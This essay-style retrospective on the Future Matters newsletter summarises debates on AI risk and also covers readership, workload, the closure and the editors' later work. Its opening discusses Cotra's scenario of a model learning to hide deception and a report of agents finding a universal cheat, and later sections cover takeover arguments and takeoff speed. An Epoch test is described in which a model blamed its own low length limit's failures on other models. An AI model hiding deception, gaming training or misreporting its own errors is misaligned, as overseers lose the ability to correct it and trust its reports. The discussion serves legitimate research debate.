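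Cotra thought that penalising early signs of deception could make matters worse. Magma would see less deception, but perhaps because Alex had learned to hide it. She would rather companies stopped and looked for the cause, using specially designed tests and tools that examine a model's inner workings. By 2026, the evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research had investigated an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and found that AI agents had developed a universal cheat. That fits Cotra's account of the training game, but does not show that the agents wanted power.

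In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) summarised the usual argument for AI risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals; those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and such systems could take control of the future, suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources, so the future will probably be very bad. She then listed the gaps she saw in this argument.

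Her first doubt was about goals. A system that always does whatever best serves a single aim has reason to seize every useful resource, but a system can be useful without behaving like that. Grace imagined a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules for different situations. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for surprising new methods or trying to improve itself.

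Grace disagreed with Cotra about what companies will want. Cotra compared Alex to a creative employee, who is more useful than one who follows procedures strictly. Grace thought employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules. Both are right about some jobs, but Cotra's example is scientific research, where following known procedures is often not enough. Grace's argument is stronger for most of the economy than for the systems Cotra feared.

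Grace also doubted that imperfect goals would be disastrous. An AI whose values differed from yours about as much as another person's do might be no worse to have in charge than that person. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving even one thing out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answered that AI does not usually make that kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system trained on many photographs almost never leaves it out. She made an exception for a system that only pretends to share our goals until it is free to act, since its real goals could be anything. Cotra's Alex is close to being such a system, so Grace's argument gives little reassurance if Cotra is right about training.

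Van der Merwe and Stafforini asked Grace about corporations, which also pursue goals, can do things that no individual can, and do not want quite what people want, yet have not destroyed humanity. If the three-step argument were enough to establish catastrophe, it would seem to do so for corporations too. Grace did not conclude that AI is safe, and found it plausible that AI would create far more powerful agents with bad goals. But she argued that the three-step argument needs numbers for how powerful these agents will be, how much of the new cognitive work will go towards goals at all, and how much of that will go towards goals people would rather avoid.

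The comparison helps rebut the claim that misaligned goals alone lead to doom. It is less reassuring about Alex, because a corporation depends on human staff who can refuse, resign or report it, while copies of Alex could do the work without them. Governments are also more powerful than corporations, and some have done far more harm.

Grace reached her figure of 7% by giving a probability to each part of the argument and combining them. Her intuitive estimate was similar, perhaps 10%, though she worried that the calculated figure had influenced it and that social pressure made her judgement less reliable. She had become more worried about AI since joining the field in 2009, because it had progressed faster than she expected. She did not see a 7% chance as a reason for complacency, and in a separate post, summarised in #6, she urged people concerned about AI risk to consider campaigning to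 slow AI down. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that governments and the public did not yet support even modest measures, and compared the idea to climate activists in 1950 calling for an immediate ban on car sales.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) thought current alignment techniques were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. They argued that existing work already answered Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them. Cotra's scenario is one such version, because it explains how a particular kind of training could produce dangerous goals. The scenario still needs evidence that training would have that effect, and Grace's demand for numbers is hardest to meet on this point.

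### Lock-in and the speed of takeoff

Finnveden considered a feature of the world locked in if a reasonable, very well-informed observer would expect it to last for an extremely long time. In Future Matters #7, he explained how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, could store a set of values without error and run institutions that faithfully pursued them. He said these institutions could last for millions or even trillions of years if the world's major powers agreed to protect them. He thought it would be a "huge tragedy" if a small group imposed its values this way, but lasting protection for human rights could count as lock-in too.

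Davidson studied AI takeoff, which he measured as the time from when AI can automate 20% of human cognitive tasks to when it can automate 100%. His median estimate was about three years.

He admitted to Future Matters that 20% was fairly arbitrary. He wanted a point when AI had already changed the economy enough to get governments' attention but the most dangerous period had not yet begun. The measure works less well if progress is slow, because if AI takes 20 years to reach 20%, it will have automated about 1% of tasks a year, which might look like ordinary technological progress.

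The speed of takeoff affects how much people can learn before they face dangerous AI. In a slow takeoff, researchers could spend years studying deceptive systems in the laboratory and testing remedies. In a fast one, they might have only months, unless companies agreed to slow down.

In his model, Davidson assumed that an AI's capability depends on what he called effective training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train the AI multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can automate 20% of tasks. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, takeoff would last four years with a 10,000-fold gap and two years with a 100-fold gap.

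Davidson had several reasons to think the gap might be small, though he considered none of them strong evidence. Differences in brain size between people correlate with modest differences in cognitive ability. Extrapolating from this to a brain several times larger, he thought 10 to 100 times more effective compute might be enough to cross the gap. Chimpanzee brains are also not very much smaller than ours, yet people are far more intelligent. But brains may differ in many ways besides size, and AI may not improve with scale as brains do.

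His third reason was that businesses usually need decades to reorganise their work around a new tool, as they did with computers. If AI improves quickly, they will not have that time, so AI may not automate 20% of their work until it is good enough to fit in with little help. By then it may be close to doing everything. However, tasks vary greatly in how long they take, how much social knowledge they require and how serious mistakes are, so AI might master some long before others, which would widen the gap.

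The model also predicted AGI about ten years earlier than Cotra's forecasting model had. About six of those years came from AI helping to design chips and algorithms before it could do every job. Most of the rest came from higher spending. Davidson thought a $1 trillion training run could be worthwhile if AI could automate half the economy and produce $25 trillion of value a year.

He also argued that as soon as people had trained AI, they would have enough computing power to run enormous numbers of copies. Doubling the size of a model doubles the computation needed to run it but quadruples the computation needed to train it. On the median estimate from Cotra's model, training AGI would take about 10 billion times as much computation as the largest public training run at the time, but running each copy would take only 100,000 times as much as running a copy of the existing model. The number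 of copies that one training run's computing power could support would therefore grow 100,000-fold, for example from 10 million to 1 trillion.

Davidson thought a hundred billion systems slightly less capable than AGI might be enough to replace human researchers, so a trillion AGIs would not be needed. The systems could, for example, make a hundred attempts at each problem and choose the best. AI could then automate research before any single system was as capable as a human scientist. The argument weakens if AGI is easier to train. If training took only 10,000 times as much computation, running each copy would take 100 times as much, and the number of copies would rise from 10 million to just 1 billion.

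More copies of an AI would produce more ideas, but not more chips to test them on. Davidson most wanted to investigate next how far algorithmic progress depends on thinking and how far on experiments. If it depends mostly on thinking, automated researchers could make progress extremely fast; if mostly on experiments, the supply of computing power would hold them back. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the leading AI companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so some of the feedback he modelled is under way. It is harder to say whether takeoff has begun by his definition, because AI companies' own work is not representative of all cognitive tasks.

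## Readership, workload and the decision to stop

Future Matters had a small audience. The editors counted between 1,000 and 1,800 impressions (views added up across platforms) per issue, or between 9,000 and 16,200 over the whole run. The number of distinct readers was probably lower, because anyone who opened an issue on both Substack and the EA Forum could be counted twice.

A growing share of the views came from Substack. The editors attributed this to rising subscriptions there and to the lack of an equivalent subscription service on the Forum. They charted the growth in subscriptions but did not give a total in the text. A substantial fraction of subscribers came from other EA newsletters, which suggests that Future Matters mostly reached people who already followed the movement.

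The Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Newsletter is much larger. It passed 60,000 subscribers in mid-2025, according to Sarah (2026), who had recently stopped running the EA Forum. This figure is not directly comparable, because many subscribers never open a given email and it dates from two years after Future Matters closed. Still, if only a tenth of them opened an issue, that would be 6,000 people, more than three times the highest count for Future Matters. The EA Newsletter also has a broader purpose, as a monthly bulletin on the whole movement, and the Centre's staff have worked to make it grow. Future Matters was for people who wanted to keep up with research on one part of the movement's concerns.

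An issue's karma, the score it received from Forum users' votes, is a rough measure of how much people there liked it. The table shows the karma and comments for each of van der Merwe and Stafforini's nine issues as of 13 May 2026.

| Issue | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| #0 | 109 | 20 |
| #1 | 57 | 2 |
| #2 | 52 | 0 |
| #3 | 70 | 2 |
| #4 | 59 | 0 |
| #5 | 31 | 5 |
| #6 | 58 | 2 |
| #7 | 54 | 0 |
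| #8 | 81 | 5 |

The first issue has nearly twice the median score of 58 and more than half of all the comments, many of them about the format. People may have been voting partly for the idea of the newsletter. The last issue has the second-highest score, perhaps helped by the news that the editors were pausing. The low score of #5 is harder to explain, since it covered MacAskill's new book and included the interview with Cotra.

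These scores cannot show whether readership rose or fell, because people who read only on Substack gave no karma. The newsletter started little discussion. Three issues received no comments, although the editors had found some of their best material in the comments on other people's posts.

### The cost of an issue

Each editor spent at least two to three days on every issue, considerably longer than they had expected. That comes to at least 4–6 person-days per issue, or 36–54 over the nine issues, not counting their assistant's time. One person would need about seven to eleven weeks of full-time work to do the same. Most issues came out about five weeks apart, so the newsletter would have taken each editor roughly a tenth of full-time working hours.

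The editors summarised 168 works individually. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 1.7 to 2.6 hours per work. These hours also include the interviews and the material they looked at but left out, so writing each summary took less time.

Whether the editors' time was well spent depends partly on how much time the newsletter saved its readers. Each issue took the editors at least 32–48 hours. If it saved each reader ten minutes of searching, 190 to 290 readers would be enough to offset those hours. That many readers is plausible for a newsletter with at least 1,000 impressions per issue, although some of those impressions must have been glances. But the editors were experienced researchers, and an hour of their time might have been worth more to the causes they cared about than an hour of a typical reader's.

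They considered Future Matters a worthwhile experiment that "met (but did not surpass)" their expectations. They did not say what those expectations were, so outsiders cannot check this.

### From pause to closure

The newsletter ended in two steps. In issue #8, published on 21 March 2023 under the usernames Pablo and matthew.vandermerwe, the editors said they were pausing new issues because they wanted to use the first anniversary to decide where to take the project. They promised to share their thoughts in a separate post and invite input from readers.

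On 9 May, seven weeks later, van der Merwe posted a comment under that issue on behalf of both editors, who had by then decided to stop. There is no sign that they asked readers for advice in the meantime, although they may have done so privately. On 21 May Stafforini edited the Forum's entry on Future Matters, which describes the newsletter in the past tense.

The editors said they were stopping to work on new projects, which they did not name. They presumably had other things to do when they started the newsletter too, so something must have made it seem a worse use of their time than it had a year earlier.

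One such change was that they now knew how much work the newsletter took, even after handing over publishing and shortening most entries. They did not discuss publishing less often or covering fewer works, either of which would have reduced the work. The workload was a good reason to shrink the newsletter, but they needed further reasons to stop it altogether.

### The case for a newsletter about AI

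The editors' other reasons for stopping were about AI. They thought a general newsletter on longtermism and existential risk had become less valuable since they started, relative to one devoted to AI risk. AI had come to dominate the newsletter, and they were surprised by how seriously the public and the media had begun to take AI risk and by the momentum behind measures to slow AI down.

Issue #8 contained several signs of this shift. Ezra Klein had written a column about AI risk in *The New York Times*, and the editors found its publication and positive reception more noteworthy than its content. A Monmouth poll found that 55% of Americans were worried about AI posing an existential risk, while only 9% thought AI would do more good than harm. The Elders, a group of world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, announced that it would start working on existential risk.

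All this supports covering AI more, but it does not show that covering other risks had become less useful in absolute terms. Such coverage may have become more useful as other writers turned to AI. The same issue included work on hotlines between governments, rules for virology laboratories and the next pandemic. Juan Cambeiro gave a 19% chance that another pandemic would kill more than 20 million people within a decade. Ord, whose estimates Kosonen had cited in her interview, thought unaligned AI was three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. Those estimates would justify giving AI the most space while still covering pandemics.

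The editors could also have turned Future Matters into an AI newsletter. They rejected this because they did not think they were the best people to run one, and because several good ones already existed. They named four:

- *Import AI*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic
- *AI Safety Newsletter*, from Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety
- *ChinAI*, in which Jeffrey Ding follows AI in China
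- *Navigating AI Risks*, by Campos and colleagues

In #8, the editors recommended five recent newsletters, all about AI, including two on European policy. *Import AI*, then at issue 321, and *ChinAI*, at issue 216, were far better established than Future Matters.

A tenth issue of Future Matters would therefore have had plenty of competition for AI readers. But the existing newsletters had their own focuses, as the editors acknowledged. A reader who relied on Future Matters for philosophy, biosecurity and nuclear risk as well as AI could not get the same mix from *ChinAI*. It is hard to say how well the four newsletters replaced Future Matters in the long run, because it is unconfirmed which of them still publish in 2026.

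### The forecast about GPT-4

The editors' last reason for stopping was that AI might soon do much of their work. They thought GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight weeks before the closing statement, could already collect and summarise material "tolerably well". They expected people could mostly delegate these tasks to AI within a few months.

AI summarisation would have greatly reduced the work of producing the newsletter, which was a reason to continue. It would also have made each issue less valuable, because readers could get summaries without waiting for the editors. The editors emphasised the second effect and said that AI's progress had made them more reluctant to spend time on the project.

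At about the same time, Rethink Priorities paused a similar project, a weekly series that summarised the top posts on the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong. Its writer had moved to another job at Rethink Priorities, which planned to hire a successor.

The forecast was strongest for summarising a text that someone has already chosen. The EA Forum later carried automated summaries of posts, and Stafforini's own site has AI-generated abstracts, including one for Moorhouse's *Space governance* (2022), the profile to which the editors had given their longest early summary. The five-sentence abstract explains why space governance might matter in the short and long term, lists areas for progress, such as arms control and space debris, and mentions that advanced AI could make early work obsolete.

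The abstract would help a reader decide whether to open the profile, but it doesn't show which of Moorhouse's arguments is strongest. Its last sentence, that significant uncertainties make the issue "uncertain and complex", is almost circular. The editors' seven bullet points took more work but gave readers much more of the argument.

Unlike summarizing, selecting requires an editor to decide which of hundreds of new works deserve attention and what is important about each one. An accurate summary of Klein's column, for example, would have described his argument, but the editors thought the news was where it had appeared. To recognize that, they had to know what their readers had already heard many times and what would surprise them.

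Gathering everything new from a list of sources is easier to automate than choosing what to leave out. The editors' email alerts could not do the choosing, which nearly every entry in the newsletter required.

Some of the best recent evidence on this kind of judgement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested whether AI models could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, which included writing short research reports, designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

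*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

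Some of their mistakes would matter in a newsletter too. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put in so much information that the chart communicated nothing clearly, whereas Epoch's human designer produced a simple one.

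Newer models had similar trouble. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models she tested met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results are evidence against letting a model choose material unsupervised. They are weaker evidence against the editors' forecast, which was only that people could *mostly* delegate the work. A draft that meets 65% of a demanding standard may still save an editor a lot of time. Epoch's tasks also included original research, which is harder than reporting on others' research. Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

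The editors were probably right about most of the summarising by 2026. It is less clear that they were right about the date, since none of this evidence shows what GPT-4 could have done for a newsletter in the second half of 2023. They were too optimistic about selection if they meant that a model could soon choose the contents of an issue as well as they did. The newsletter might still have been worth producing, in much less than two or three days per editor, if the editors had chosen the works, let a model draft the entries and then added their own doubts.

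### What the editors did next

Van der Merwe went on to work on AI governance. In May 2024, he published *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* with Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. The article discusses how tort law, which lets people sue for harm, could encourage responsible AI development before and after governments introduce specific regulations. Van der Merwe is now a research fellow at GovAI, where he studies how people could cause harm through cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

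Stafforini spent much of his time making the movement's ideas available in other languages, including as director of Tlön, a small nonprofit that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. His Forum profile, *Pablo*, lists the May 2024 launch of *La bisagra de la historia* ("The hinge of history"), a Spanish-language podcast he co-hosts. A copy of the profile shows 119 karma for the announcement, more than any issue of Future Matters had received.

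In March 2025 Stafforini and two colleagues officially launched Altruismo Eficaz, a Spanish-language library of writing from the effective altruism movement. According to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net*, its translations totalled more than 650,000 words and included the movement's introductory handbook and hundreds of mostly brief entries from the wiki he had helped to start. As with Future Matters, everything was available as audio as well as text.

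Stafforini has since left his post at Tlön and is no longer active on the EA Forum or Metaculus, although he belongs to Samotsvety, the group whose forecasts the newsletter had reported. He writes in *About* that he now works for Epoch AI, where he is in charge of automating its workflows.
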